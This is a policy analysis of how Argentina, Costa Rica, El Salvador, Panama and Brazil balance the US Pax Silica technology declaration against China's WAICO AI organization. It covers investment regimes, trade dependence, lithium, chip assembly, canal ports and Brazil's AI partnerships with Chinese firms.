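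The lower house passed the bill on 24 June by 130 votes to 106, with seven abstentions (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei’s ‘Super RIGI’ investment bill approved by lower house*, 2026). Quirno announced the Pax Silica decision the same day. The timing suited the government, which could present the diplomatic decision and the promised tax breaks to foreign investors together.

The Super RIGI bill met more resistance in the Senate. *El Súper RIGI vuelve a trabarse en el Senado* (Sieira, 2026) reports that the government failed to get the committee report it wanted on 2 September because allied senators asked for more changes to protect national industry. By then the government had accepted a minimum share for local suppliers and a requirement that large data centres have their own electrical substations, according to *Super-RIGI* (M24Digital, 2026). *El oficialismo acepta cambios al Súper RIGI para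 obtener el dictamen* (Lucero Torres, 2026) notes that these amendments meant the bill would have to return to the lower house. In early September the bill was still not law, and the committees had adjourned for another week.

On 29 October, the Senate approved a different investment regime, for medium-sized projects too small for RIGI. It covers sectors such as agribusiness and the energy transition, according to Sieira (2026), in *Senado aprobó un RIGI para inversiones medianas en economías regionales llamado RIIR*.

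Economy Minister Luis Caputo defended the Super RIGI as a way to attract industries Argentina does not have. Some critics accept that aim. *El Súper RIGI* (2026), by the Argentine think tank Fundar, agrees that a country with such an unstable history needs to offer investors clear rules, but objects that guarantees are not the same as unlimited concessions. *Súper RIGI* (Lozano and Rameri, 2026) is harsher and prefers Brazil's data centre incentives, which require companies to give something in return. Universidad Austral notes that the bill as submitted had no environmental requirements, unlike schemes elsewhere in the region. The rule on substations may ease the strain on local grids but does not address water use or emissions.

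### The dispute over joining

Maximiliano Ferraro, a deputy who leads the centrist Civic Coalition, complained that the government had negotiated the country's resources without informing Congress (Lomez, 2026, *Maximiliano Ferraro alertó por la adhesión de Argentina a Pax Silica*). In a *Proyecto de Resolución* in the Cámara de Diputados, he asks the foreign ministry whether the texts are binding, what the United States promised, and whether the provinces had a say. He also wants to know whether Argentina can draw on $250 million that Washington has pledged to an investment consortium for energy and mineral supply chains.

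The Declaration states that it has no legal force, which answers the first question. The question about the provinces is harder for the government, because any promise about future mineral supply depends on resources that the provinces own.

María Teresa García, a Peronist deputy, attacked Pax Silica itself in a separate *Proyecto de Resolución* (2026) in the Cámara de Diputados, calling it the agro-export model of the 21st century. She means that Argentina would sell lithium as it once sold grain and beef, and import the finished technology. Her claim that the country is giving up all processing and technology transfer is overstated, since the February agreement covers processing as well as mining and the Declaration encourages partnerships in refining. But neither text guarantees a refinery, and Quirno's description of Argentina as a "supplier" gives her some support.

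Supporters read the same texts and predict the opposite. In *Proyecto de Declaración*, Giudici, Arabia and colleagues (2026) welcome Pax Silica as a way for Argentina to move from extracting lithium brine to producing battery-grade chemicals, and eventually to making batteries for data centres and electric vehicles. They point out that technology companies have begun to finance mines directly to secure their supplies. They also write that membership "could" improve access to loans and guarantees from the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender, but their draft names no loan, buyer or factory that Argentina had obtained by signing.

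An early result came from Europe at the start of July, when Quirno and his German counterpart, Johann Wadephul, signed a declaration of intent on critical minerals and rare earths, according to *Germany and Argentina sign raw material partnership* (2026). Germany had joined Pax Silica at the same summit as Argentina, but it had its own reasons to look for suppliers and might well have signed anyway. A German buyer would help Argentina rely less on China without relying more on the United States.

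### Washington's money and China's trade

The United States has given Milei unusual financial support. In October 2025, shortly before Argentina's midterm elections, the US Treasury agreed to a $20 billion currency swap line with the country's central bank and bought pesos to support the exchange rate. A swap line lets a central bank borrow another country's currency against its own. Argentina drew $2.5 billion and had repaid it by January 2026. In February the two governments signed the trade and investment agreement that Quirno praised. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Signs the United States–Argentina Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment* (2026) presents it as a model for the Americas.

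China's swap line is older and has been harder to give up. It totals 130 billion yuan, about $18 billion, of which Argentina had drawn 35 billion yuan, about $5 billion. The American line was slightly larger, but Argentina had borrowed twice as much under the Chinese one. In April 2025 Donald Trump's envoy for Latin America, Mauricio Claver-Carone, said publicly that he wanted the Chinese line to end. That same month the two central banks extended the drawn part until mid-2026. Milei's government evidently preferred displeasing Washington to repaying $5 billion at once. Paying down that debt would be better evidence of a break with Beijing than signing Pax Silica was.

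Argentina's trade also shifted toward China. China bought between 7% and 8% of Argentina's exports in 2024 and about a tenth in 2025, roughly the same share as the United States that year. But China supplied more than a fifth of Argentina's imports in 2025, while the United States supplied about a tenth.

Part of the increase came from Milei's economic policies. His government removed import restrictions while the peso was strong, which made Chinese goods cheaper. In September 2025 it briefly suspended export taxes on grain, and Chinese buyers ordered dozens of shiploads of soybeans just as Washington was preparing its rescue. The sales infuriated American soybean farmers, who were losing Chinese customers at the time.

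The United States cannot easily replace China as a customer for Argentina because it exports many of the same farm products as Argentina. Washington raised its low-tariff quota for Argentine beef to 100,000 tonnes for 2026, but China's quota was about five times as large. Even so, Argentina sends a far smaller share of its exports to China than Chile does.

Argentina's lithium industry depends on China for investment as well as sales. China buys most of the country's lithium exports. The Chinese company Ganfeng holds the largest stake in Cauchari-Olaroz, a major operation in Jujuy, and opened its wholly owned Mariana plant in Salta in February 2025. Zijin, also Chinese, began production at Tres Quebradas in Catamarca later that year. All three operations started up before Argentina joined Pax Silica, two of them under Milei. RIGI, the government's main incentive for mining, is open to investors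 of any nationality, so it does not favour American companies over Chinese ones.

China has lost some political ground. Soon after taking office in December 2023, Milei turned down membership of BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China and Brazil. His government also halted a Chinese-backed radio telescope in San Juan province. The national government could make both decisions alone, at little cost to exporters or provincial budgets.

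The figures up to the end of 2025 therefore show no reduction in economic ties with China under Milei. Trade and lithium production by Chinese companies both grew, and the swap debt remained. These figures predate Argentina's entry into Pax Silica in June 2026, so they don't measure its effect. Atlantic Council's *From alignment to action* (2026), written two months before Argentina joined, warned that if American engagement stayed limited and did not reach beyond Buenos Aires while Chinese companies kept expanding, Argentines would conclude that the United States struggles to deliver large, long-term investments. Governors in Jujuy and Salta can already see Chinese investment producing lithium at Ganfeng's plants.

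## Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama: small states with different things to offer

The three Central American signatories have less to sell to the AI industry than Chile or Argentina, and they sell little to China. Costa Rica has almost thirty years of experience with semiconductors, Panama has its canal, and El Salvador offers light regulation and a government keen to use AI. All three also belong to the Shield of the Americas.

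Joining Pax Silica in June 2026 carried little commercial risk for Costa Rica and El Salvador. Panama had already faced economic pressure from Beijing in February, during the dispute over its canal ports.

### Costa Rica: chips without the old factory

Costa Rica's government treats membership of Pax Silica mainly as a credential to show chip companies. Foreign Minister Manuel Tovar, who had run the negotiations, led the delegation that took the country into the group on 26 June. He said joining brought Costa Rica "closer to our strategic partner, the United States" and would generate investment and economic security, according to Murillo (2026), in *País se une a iniciativa para fortalecer desarrollo de tecnologías*. Arianna Arce, the acting trade minister, said it confirmed Costa Rica as a reliable place for high-value investment. Paula Bogantes, the science and technology minister, called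 it recognition of decades of work.

Intel, the US company that built Costa Rica's chip industry, has been pulling back. In 1996 it chose Costa Rica for a plant to assemble and test chips, the last stage of production. At this stage, machines cut a finished silicon wafer into chips, mount each one in a package that connects it to a circuit board, and check that it works. Intel moved this work to Asia in 2014 but kept its engineers in Costa Rica. It later brought assembly and testing back, and in 2023 it announced $1.2 billion of further investment.

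In July 2025 Intel said it would again move assembly and testing out of Costa Rica, to larger sites in Vietnam and Malaysia. It planned to keep more than 2,000 of its roughly 3,400 Costa Rican employees, in engineering and corporate services. Costa Rica signed the Declaration almost a year after its best-known chip company decided to end production there.

Intel was cutting costs after heavy losses, and nothing in the Declaration would have prevented the cuts. Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, so a supply chain organized by membership would look quite different from Intel's. Costa Rica has one new opportunity to lobby Washington about Intel. The US government agreed in August 2025 to take about a tenth of the company's shares, although the stake carries no board seat.

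Costa Rica's remaining strengths are its engineers, its tax-free industrial zones and a large medical device industry that already works to exacting standards. The United States also chose it in 2023 as a partner under the CHIPS Act, the US law that subsidizes semiconductor production. Pax Silica added a diplomatic component to that cooperation.

The United States buys almost half of Costa Rica's goods exports and supplies more than a third of its imports. China buys only about 2% of the exports and supplies roughly 15% of the imports, although the two countries have had a free trade agreement since 2011. Beijing could therefore do little to punish Costa Rica by buying less.

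### A 5G rule older than Pax Silica

Costa Rica had already gone further against Chinese technology than the Declaration asks. In August 2023 President Rodrigo Chaves issued a decree on 5G networks that admits only suppliers from countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. China has not joined, so the decree shut out Huawei, which had supplied earlier networks for ICE, the state telecoms company.

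Unlike the Declaration, the decree has legal force and a test that an official can apply. But the test is crude, because whether a government has signed a cybercrime treaty is weak evidence of whether a particular company's equipment is safe. South Korea had not joined the convention either when Chaves issued the decree, so Samsung also failed the test, though the United States later welcomed South Korea as a founding member of Pax Silica.

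Huawei challenged the decree in court, and opposition legislators criticized it. In early 2025 the United States revoked the visas of several of those legislators and of former president Óscar Arias, who had established relations with Beijing in 2007. Washington thus pressured individual Costa Ricans over Chinese technology a year before it did the same to Chilean officials over the Hong Kong cable.

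The rule has not led to a quick 5G rollout by ICE, the state company. On the day Costa Rica joined Pax Silica, the comptroller general extended the deadline for deciding appeals over ICE's 5G tender, Murillo reported.

### Continuity under Laura Fernández

Laura Fernández, Chaves' chosen successor, took office on 8 May 2026. She kept 22 of the 39 cabinet members, according to The Rio Times' *Latin American Pulse for Saturday, May 9, 2026* (2026). Chaves became minister of the presidency and finance minister. Tovar, who had worked on attracting chip companies, moved from the trade ministry to run the foreign ministry. Fernández chose Douglas Soto, one of her vice presidents, to also serve as ambassador in Washington, citing the importance of relations with the United States.

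A.M. Costa Rica's *Costa Rica Signs U.S. Agreement Against Drug Trafficking* (2026) reported that she and Chaves had both met Donald Trump and Marco Rubio in March. Unlike in Chile, the policy of closeness to Washington predated the election, and the new president continued it.

Fernández took the oath in the National Stadium, which China built as a gift after Costa Rica broke with Taiwan. Costa Rica keeps its diplomatic and trade relations with Beijing, and the 5G decree applies to only one kind of network.

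Costa Rica has kept looking for investors since June. In October its trade promotion agency, PROCOMER (2026), sought them at SEMICON West, an industry fair in San Francisco, and described the trip as part of continuing efforts. In November a private scheme called Skill Forward began offering training and certificates for work in semiconductors and high-tech services, according to The Costa Rica News' *Private Initiative to Train High-Tech and Semiconductor Talent in Costa Rica* (2026). Both fit the aims ministers set out when Costa Rica joined Pax Silica, but both would probably have happened anyway.

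### El Salvador: a customer and a testing ground

El Salvador seems to have been a late addition. On the first day of the June summit, Helberg named the governments that had joined or would sign that week, and Jewish Insider's list of them omits El Salvador. According to *From Blacklist Screening to Proof of Origin* (Hamamoto, 2026), the State Department's fact sheet of 26 June includes El Salvador among ten new signatories. The fact sheet does not list Paraguay, so reports that Paraguay signed are doubtful.

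Milena Mayorga, the Salvadoran ambassador in Washington, announced the decision. According to Dinero, a Salvadoran business outlet, she presented it as recognition of the country's progress in digital public services and a way to attract investment. Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, said at the ceremony that signing strengthened El Salvador's standing as a reliable partner.

Mayorga also called El Salvador a regional leader in data centres and nuclear energy. The country passed a nuclear energy law in 2024 but has no nuclear power station.

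El Salvador can offer favorable laws, and President Nayib Bukele's government can pass them quickly because his party controls the legislature. A 2023 statute exempts technology companies from income tax and import duties for 15 years. In February 2025, the legislature passed a law to promote AI, which created a national AI agency and gives registered developers legal protections. More than a year before the summit, El Salvador had therefore adopted the friendly regulation that the AI Opportunity Statement calls for.

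US companies have responded with products. Alas (2026), in *Qué es Pax Silica y cómo beneficia a El Salvador con IA*, links the country's membership to three projects:

- Nemotron, a family of openly available AI models from the US chip company Nvidia
- DoctorSV, a telemedicine service that the government launched in late 2025 with help from Google
- AI tools in public schools, for which Elon Musk's company xAI agreed in December 2025 to supply its chatbot, Grok, to more than a million students over two years

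In each case El Salvador uses AI made by others. The company supplying it gains users, experience and a government willing to try a product across a whole country. That can be valuable, but it also means Salvadoran patients and pupils bear more of the risk if a system works badly.

El Salvador's role in the physical supply chain is small. It makes no advanced chips and has no significant production of critical minerals. It ended a ban on metal mining in December 2024, but the main prospect is gold. National peak electricity demand is a little over one gigawatt, about as much as the largest AI data centre sites now need, so a site of that size would require its own power station.

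### El Salvador's ties to both powers

Trade and remittances give the United States far more influence over El Salvador than any technology agreement could. It buys about a third of the country's exports and supplies more than a quarter of its imports. China supplies nearly a fifth of the imports but buys almost none of the exports. Remittances, mostly from the United States, equal around a quarter of GDP.

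A trade agreement with the United States places firmer obligations on El Salvador than Pax Silica does. The two governments announced a framework in November 2025, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on Frameworks for Agreements on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), and the full agreement followed in 2026.

World Trade Institute's *El Salvador* (2026) reproduces the text, which uses "shall", a word the Declaration avoids. One clause obliges El Salvador to ban imports of goods made wholly or partly with forced labour. The clause names no country, but the United States uses a similar ban at home mainly against goods from Xinjiang, in western China, including materials for solar panels. The clause would give Washington a stronger legal argument against Salvadoran imports of such goods than the Declaration would.

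China has paid for some of the most visible buildings of Bukele's presidency. El Salvador switched recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 2018, shortly before he took office, and he secured a package of Chinese grants the following year. China funded the national library in central San Salvador, which opened in 2023, and a football stadium for about 50,000 people, where work began the same year.

Pax Silica does not require Bukele to give any of this up. The Declaration addresses undue control of critical infrastructure, and a stadium would not normally count as that. A Chinese offer to build a government data centre would be more relevant.

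None of the projects Helberg presented at the summit was specific to El Salvador. The company deals came earlier and depend on Bukele's laws and his personal ties to American technology executives. His government has so far gained little from Pax Silica beyond recognition from Washington.

### Panama's canal and its chip plans

Panama joined Pax Silica on 26 June to strengthen its position as a destination for investment, innovation and technology, according to Crítica's *Panamá se incorpora a Pax Silica para potenciar el desarrollo tecnológico* (2026). La Estrella de Panamá's *Panamá se incorpora a Pax Silica para potenciar la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that semiconductors and AI were the priorities.

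Panama's main asset is its location. The canal carries 5–6% of the world's maritime trade, and the country's ports handle about 10 million standard containers a year, according to a company press release that CIO Influence published. About three-quarters of the canal's cargo is going to or from the United States, and roughly a fifth is going to or from China.

The Panama Canal matters more for heavy goods such as copper, transformers and cooling equipment than for chips, because the most advanced chips are light and valuable enough to send by air. Chilean copper bound for the eastern United States passes through the canal, so Panama could be useful to other Latin American members as well as to Washington.

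Panama also wants to package and test chips. In July 2023 the United States made it a partner under the same CHIPS Act fund as Costa Rica and paid for a study by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, according to the International Trade Administration's *Panama*. The OECD's *Promoting the development of the semiconductor ecosystem in Panama* praises the country's logistics and incentives for investors but finds that it still needs skilled workers, reliable utilities, and local suppliers and customers. Panama's national semiconductor strategy was still to come when the OECD wrote *Assessment and recommendations*. Costa Rica is well ahead in skilled workers and experience, even after Intel's decision.

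Panama's largest export was copper, much of it bound for China, until the Cobre Panamá mine closed in late 2023. Economic growth fell from 7.3% that year to 2.9% in 2024, largely because of the closure, according to OECD's *Examining the domestic ecosystem for semiconductors*. Without copper, Panama's own exports come to roughly $1 billion a year. The United States supplies about a quarter of its imports and China about a tenth, excluding goods re-exported through the Colón Free Zone. If the mine reopened, Panama would have a mineral to offer Pax Silica and a stronger reason to stay on good terms with Chinese buyers.

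### The Belt and Road exit and the ports

In 2017 Panama became the first Latin American country to join the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. President José Raúl Mulino announced its withdrawal in February 2025, just after Rubio visited. At the time, Trump was threatening to take back the canal, which he said China controlled. A Panamanian public authority runs the canal, but a subsidiary of the Hong Kong company CK Hutchison had operated the ports at either end, Balboa and Cristóbal, since 1997.

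In March 2025 the company agreed in principle to sell the two ports and about 40 others around the world to a group that included the US investor BlackRock and the shipping line MSC. Beijing objected, and the talks stalled. Meanwhile, Panama's comptroller general audited the concession and asked the Supreme Court to strike it down.

At the end of January 2026, the court did so. Panama's maritime authority picked the Danish company Maersk to run the terminals until the country could award a new concession, according to The Rio Times' *Latin American Pulse for February 6, 2026* (2026). By then, the buyers and sellers were considering splitting the worldwide sale into separate packages.

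China responded within a week. The Rio Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that Beijing had told state companies to stop talks on new projects in Panama, which could cost the country billions of dollars in investment. Chinese authorities asked shipping companies to consider other routes and tightened customs checks on Panamanian goods, especially bananas and coffee. Existing projects might also suffer, but Beijing had given no final instructions about them.

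Mulino said he had no interest in overriding the courts. Jack Lee, an analyst at China Macro Group, expected the response to be "carefully calibrated and largely symbolic", while The Rio Times called it active economic coercion.

Of China's measures, the freeze on new projects was the most credible threat, because state companies follow such orders and China loses little by it. Fruit and coffee are a minor part of Panama's economy. Shipping matters far more, since the canal brings in more than $5 billion a year. But Beijing asked for rerouting only where it would not add much cost, and the alternatives are longer for many voyages.

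Beijing acted almost five months before Panama signed the Declaration, so the episode does not show how China treats a country for joining Pax Silica. It may have made joining easier, since Panama had already suffered much of the harm from offending Beijing.

### A fast lane for trusted cargo

Panama is the only one of the three with its own Pax Silica project. Jewish Insider reported that at the summit Helberg announced PaxPass, an application for moving goods that the AI industry needs, and a US commitment of $50 million to finance it. By August the commitment was less definite. The State Department, working with Congress, "seeks to commit up to $50 million", according to the announcement quoted in PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*.

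The State Department calls the planned system a Silicon Highway. According to Hamamoto's summary of the funding notice, each shipment of chips, minerals or data centre equipment would carry a digital record of its origin, with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. AI software would assess each shipment's risk, and goods that had passed checks early in the journey would clear customs faster. The platform would connect to the systems that customs officers, port operators and shippers already use. Panama's ports and customs would try it first, and other members would follow if it worked.

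A signature of this kind proves who vouched for a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the container holds what the record describes. The scheme would still depend on honest inspectors and on terminal operators Washington trusts, so the removal of CK Hutchison probably made Panama a more acceptable place to start.

The State Department posted the notice on 7 August, gave applicants until 20 August and expected to make three awards. The money would go to the winning applicants, who would build the system, so most of it may never reach Panama's budget. Hamamoto wrote on 24 August that the pilot had not begun, and La Prensa's *Pax Silica* (2026) still described it as a future project on 1 September.

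### Gains so far

| | Main asset | What Pax Silica could bring | What had followed by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | Chip engineers and experience in assembly and testing | A replacement for the production Intel is moving to Asia | Continued promotion and private training; no announced replacement |
| El Salvador | Permissive laws and a government willing to adopt AI widely | Data centres and earlier access to new AI products | Diplomatic recognition; the main company deals predate membership |
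| Panama | Canal, ports and customs | More cargo and logistics business; later, chip packaging | A planned cargo pilot, with up to $50 million for those who build it |

Panama has received the most specific offer, but $50 million is about 1% of what the canal earns in a year and would not make up for the loss of large Chinese construction projects. Panama could gain more from shipping fees. If cargo with approved records does move faster through the country, shippers may send more of it that way, and Panama could earn fees for years. Bean lists the pilot among the few tangible results of Pax Silica, although it was still a plan in September.

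Costa Rica would gain most from a company's decision to build a new assembly and testing plant there, which would help it more than summits would. The Declaration's language on semiconductor partnerships gives Costa Rican officials a reason to ask for help finding an investor. But Panama wants the same kind of plant, and so do Asian members with far larger industries. The Stanford training programme could also suit Costa Rica, because member countries' institutions are meant to adopt its curriculum and Costa Rica already has engineers able to teach it.

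El Salvador gave up little by signing and could expect modest benefits. None of the three countries has joined WAICO, so none would have to leave it if the US sent the draft letter in which it asks governments to choose.

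## Brazil: joining WAICO while keeping ties with the United States

Brazil is Latin America's largest economy and had more room to choose than the small states of Central America. It signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July 2026, one day after the United States imposed a 25% tariff on most Brazilian goods. Brazil had been building AI ties with China since at least May 2025, and its minister almost certainly left for Shanghai before Washington acted, so the signature was probably not retaliation, despite the timing.

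Brazil's overall policy fits the usual definition of hedging, which means keeping useful ties with rival powers to limit the loss if one of them becomes hostile or unreliable. But the government's newest AI projects lean toward China.

### The signature and the reasons for it

Brasil de Fato names Esther Dweck, the public services minister, among the representatives at the ceremony, and she presumably signed for Brazil. Her ministry runs the federal government's digital services, so choosing her over the foreign minister suggests that Brazil was interested in technology for the state as well as diplomacy.

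The government's reasons for joining closely follow China's own description of WAICO, such as matching users of AI with suppliers and providing training, according to TeleSíntese's *Brasil participa da fundação de organização internacional WAICO* (2026). The government also expected help in coordinating national AI strategies. None of these reasons concerns the United States.

Brazilian officials have made a more political argument in international forums, saying the country should not depend on a single technological model, Chinese or Western. Xinhua's *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026) reports this position along with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's view that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. As China's state news agency, Xinhua had little reason to invent a Brazilian warning about depending on Chinese technology.

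### Ratification and Congress

The signature does not yet bind Brazil. The government said that joining would follow domestic procedures, including "eventual" ratification. In Portuguese, "eventual" means "possible", so this wording did not commit Brazil to ratifying.

Under Brazil's constitution, the president sends a treaty to Congress with an explanation from the foreign ministry. The Chamber of Deputies considers it first, starting in its foreign affairs committee, which turns the request into a draft legislative decree. The Senate votes next. If both houses approve, the president may ratify the treaty and then issue a decree that gives it force inside Brazil. The president can also stop a treaty by never sending it to Congress, or by declining to ratify it after Congress approves it.

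Brazil had not ratified the WAICO agreement by 6 November 2026, when China became the first country to do so. Brazil's Congress will want to know about costs and voting rules, which the official summaries leave out.

### What Brazil was doing before the tariff

Before 2026, Brazil's clearest statements on AI governance concerned the United Nations. The BRICS leaders, hosted by Lula in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, called for the UN to have the central role. China proposed WAICO about three weeks later. Joining an organization outside the UN was somewhat in tension with that position, which may be why the Brazilian government stressed WAICO's links to the UN when it signed.

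Brazil and China had already begun practical cooperation. During Lula's state visit to China in May 2025, the two governments signed a memorandum on AI, one of twenty agreements from the trip. Brasil de Fato's *China-Brazil AI agreement reinforces joint researches and infrastructure development* (2025) reports that it covered infrastructure, training, and exchanges of experience with applications and platforms. On 5 July, China's main economic planning agency signed a further pact to create a China-Brazil centre for AI applications. Lingua Sinica's *China Signs AI Cooperation Pact with Brazil* lists open-source services, industrial partnerships and training among its goals.

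Both agreements came before Donald Trump's first tariff threat aimed specifically at Brazil. On 9 July 2025 he announced a 50% tariff, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Until then Brazil had faced only the general 10% rate that the United States had applied to most countries in April.

Celso Amorim, Lula's chief foreign policy adviser, explained the thinking behind Brazil's policy at a security conference in Rio in June 2026, a month before the signature. He said the United States and China were the two poles of the AI race, and that neither Latin America nor Europe was leading it. He said technology "multiplies power, asymmetries and is never neutral", according to The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race*. He proposed taking neither side and drawing capital and technology from both, with BRICS and the Global South helping to keep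 the balance.

Amorim also distinguished multipolarity, in which several powers share influence, from multilateralism, in which countries act through common institutions. He argued that several powers without common institutions could divide the world into spheres of influence, and that common institutions under one dominant power could become tools of that power. WAICO fits his case for common institutions well, because it is a new institution in which developing countries have seats. His warning about a dominant power is a reason for caution about WAICO, which China proposed, hosts and may largely pay for.

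### Whether the tariff caused the signature

The tariff of 15 July ended a year-long US investigation under Section 301, a trade law that lets Washington penalize practices it considers unfair. US officials complained about Brazil's digital payment system, court rulings affecting American technology companies, and illegal deforestation. In *Brazil's Pivot Toward Beijing Is Made in Washington*, Sánchez-Garzoli and de Souza point out that the United States had a goods surplus of $14.4 billion with Brazil in 2025, more than double the 2024 surplus.

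The tariff announced in Washington on 15 July could hardly have prompted Brazil to sign in Shanghai on 16 July. Travelling from Brasília to Shanghai takes about a day, and Shanghai is 11 hours ahead. International law also normally requires a minister other than the foreign minister to carry written authority to sign a treaty. Brazil must have arranged the trip and the authority in advance, and the 29 governments needed an agreed text before they met.

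The two dates have separate explanations. Washington opened its investigation on 15 July 2025, and US law normally allows twelve months for a decision. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) notes that WAICO's founders signed on the eve of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. China holds that conference every July.

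The threat of tariffs may still have made Brazil more willing to sign with China, because a government that expected punishment anyway had less reason to avoid annoying Washington. Brazil knew for a year that a tariff might come. Lula met Trump in Washington in May 2026, and they gave a working group 30 days to deal with tariffs, The Rio Times reported. The group failed to prevent the July tariff. The first tariffs, in August 2025, had also come before most of the work on the WAICO treaty.

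India's experience suggests that tariffs alone do not determine which initiative a country joins. The United States raised its tariffs on Indian goods to 50% in August 2025, but India still signed the Pax Silica Declaration in February 2026. Earlier that month, however, the United States had agreed to reduce those tariffs. Brazil received no comparable agreement before July.

The tariff probably had more influence on what happened afterwards. Brazil invoked its Economic Reciprocity Law, which allows countermeasures, and took the dispute to the World Trade Organization. In late July it refused visas to two US officials who wanted to meet its electoral authorities before the October election. Days later, Lula and Xi Jinping agreed to speed up discussions on a trade agreement between China and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc.

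Public opinion had also shifted toward China. In a PoderData poll of 18–20 July, 52% of Brazilian voters favoured deeper commercial ties with China and 35% preferred closer relations with the United States. A year earlier, 59% had favoured the United States and 32% China. Sánchez-Garzoli and de Souza cite these figures as evidence that US pressure makes closer ties with China easier to defend at home. However, the July poll was taken after Brazil signed, so it cannot explain that decision.

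### Trade with the two powers

China bought nearly 29% of Brazil's goods exports in 2025 and supplied about a quarter of its imports. The United States bought about 11% of the exports and supplied about a sixth of the imports. Brazil depends less on Chinese customers than Chile does, but far more than Argentina or the Central American signatories do.

Sánchez-Garzoli and de Souza put China's share of Brazilian trade at roughly 37% by the end of 2025, well above its share for the full year. Trade clearly shifted away from the United States, whose share fell to a record low, while shipments to India rose by more than half. Brazil's total exports reached a record despite the first round of tariffs.

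China mainly buys soybeans, iron ore, oil and beef from Brazil, while the United States buys more manufactured goods, including aircraft and semi-finished steel. Brazil can redirect a cargo of soybeans more easily than it can find a new buyer for a regional jet. Total exports can therefore reach a record while some companies suffer serious losses, and those companies want the government to settle with Washington.

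American companies have also built up a larger stock of investment in Brazil over many decades than Chinese companies have. Sánchez-Garzoli and de Souza call China the largest source of foreign direct investment since 2015, but a country can lead in new projects for years and still own less in total.

### American clouds and chips

Most Brazilian companies that rent computing power rent it from American companies. In September 2024 Microsoft said it would spend 14.7 billion reais (about $2.7 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure in Brazil over three years. Amazon's cloud business said it would spend 10.1 billion reais (about $1.8 billion) over the decade to 2034. Both companies have run data centres in the state of São Paulo for years.

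Brazil also needs American chips. It has no factory that can make advanced processors, and Santos Dumont, its main public research supercomputer, relies heavily on Nvidia processors. If Washington restricted sales to Brazil, WAICO could not quickly make up the loss, because Chinese chipmakers cannot yet meet demand in China.

Some Brazilian specialists want the state to spend less on foreign cloud services. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a sociologist at the Federal University of ABC, told Xinhua that researchers and public bodies lack domestic infrastructure and end up supporting large foreign technology companies. Switching from American to Chinese cloud providers would not solve that problem. He favours a closer alliance with China but says Brazil needs its own strategy.

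### Chinese networks and computing projects

Brazil's treatment of Huawei, which has supplied much of the equipment in its mobile networks for two decades, is a useful precedent. In November 2020 Bolsonaro's government said it supported the non-binding principles of the Clean Network, an earlier US initiative to keep Chinese suppliers out of telecoms. A year later Brazil did what its telecoms companies wanted and auctioned its 5G frequencies without banning Huawei from commercial networks. It required only a separate network for the federal government under stricter rules.

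The largest Chinese-linked data centre project is private. In December 2025 TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, announced plans to invest more than 200 billion reais (about $38 billion) in a data centre complex in the north-eastern state of Ceará, with Brazilian partners. The sum is much larger than the Microsoft and Amazon commitments, although it covers many years and remains a plan. American export policy matters to this project too, because the United States restricts sales of its best chips to Chinese companies.

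Lula's government has also brought Chinese companies into government computing. In April 2026 the science ministry and Serpro, the state data-processing company, signed an AI agreement with iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech and language technology. The aim was to develop technology jointly for government use and to transfer knowledge to Brazil, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China Strengthen AI Co-operation to Support State Capacity* (2026).

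About five weeks after the WAICO ceremony, Lula announced a larger project, a partnership with Huawei and iFlytek to expand national supercomputing capacity and develop AI models in Portuguese. Brazil's National Education and Research Network (RNP) will carry out the project, and the machines will be located in the state of Rio de Janeiro, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026).

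Forum Macao, a body China set up to promote trade with Portuguese-speaking countries, is a source sympathetic to Beijing. But the choice of companies matters because Washington put both on its trade blacklist in 2019. In May 2025, the US Department of Commerce also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could breach American export rules. If the new machines use those chips, Brazil will gain computing power from a supply that Washington cannot cut off, but the two governments will have a new reason for a dispute.

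Brazil had already found iFlytek in April through ordinary bilateral talks, and WAICO was not yet operating, so the project probably did not come from WAICO. This makes it harder to say what WAICO adds for a country that Chinese companies were courting anyway.

### Rare earths without an agreement

Brazil has about 21 million tonnes of rare earth reserves, second only to China. These metals go into electric motor magnets, chips, batteries and weapons. The hard step is refining, which means separating chemically similar metals. China controls about 91% of the world's refining, according to an International Energy Agency figure cited in The Star.

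Lula told Trump in May that Brazil's critical mineral deposits were open to investors from the United States, China or anywhere else who were willing to refine in Brazil. The two presidents did not sign a memorandum on critical minerals. Argentina had signed one with the United States in February and Chile had agreed a joint declaration in March, so Brazil was holding out for more than its neighbours had received.

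Brazil demands that its critical minerals be refined at home, a condition that goes further than anything in the Pax Silica Declaration. Its government has backed this condition with a critical minerals bill that offered $5 billion in tax credits to keep processing in the country.

In June, Brazil's only producing rare earth mine was Serra Verde, in the central state of Goiás. A US company had bid $2.8 billion for it, and opponents were contesting the bid in the Supreme Court. Lula can welcome investors from everywhere, but his preference may have little effect on who ends up owning a mine, because judges, state governments and rival bidders also influence the outcome.

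Amorim told the Rio conference that strategic considerations must prevail over economic ones when Brazil exploits these minerals. Larissa Wachholz, a former government adviser at the Brazilian Centre for International Relations, argued there for keeping the same investment rules for capital from every country, saying that they protect Brazil from pressure over where its exports go. The two positions may clash if the government considers the highest bidder a strategic risk.

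### The national AI plan and the AI bill

Brazil's national AI plan sets aside about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) for 2024–2028. The largest share, 13.8 billion reais, is for business innovation, and 5.8 billion is for infrastructure and development. Slides in RNP's *Plano Brasileiro de IA* list clean electricity, varied national databases and a young population among Brazil's strengths, and put investment in infrastructure and research first among its challenges. The budget would pay for a useful public supercomputer but would not make Brazil independent of foreign cloud providers.

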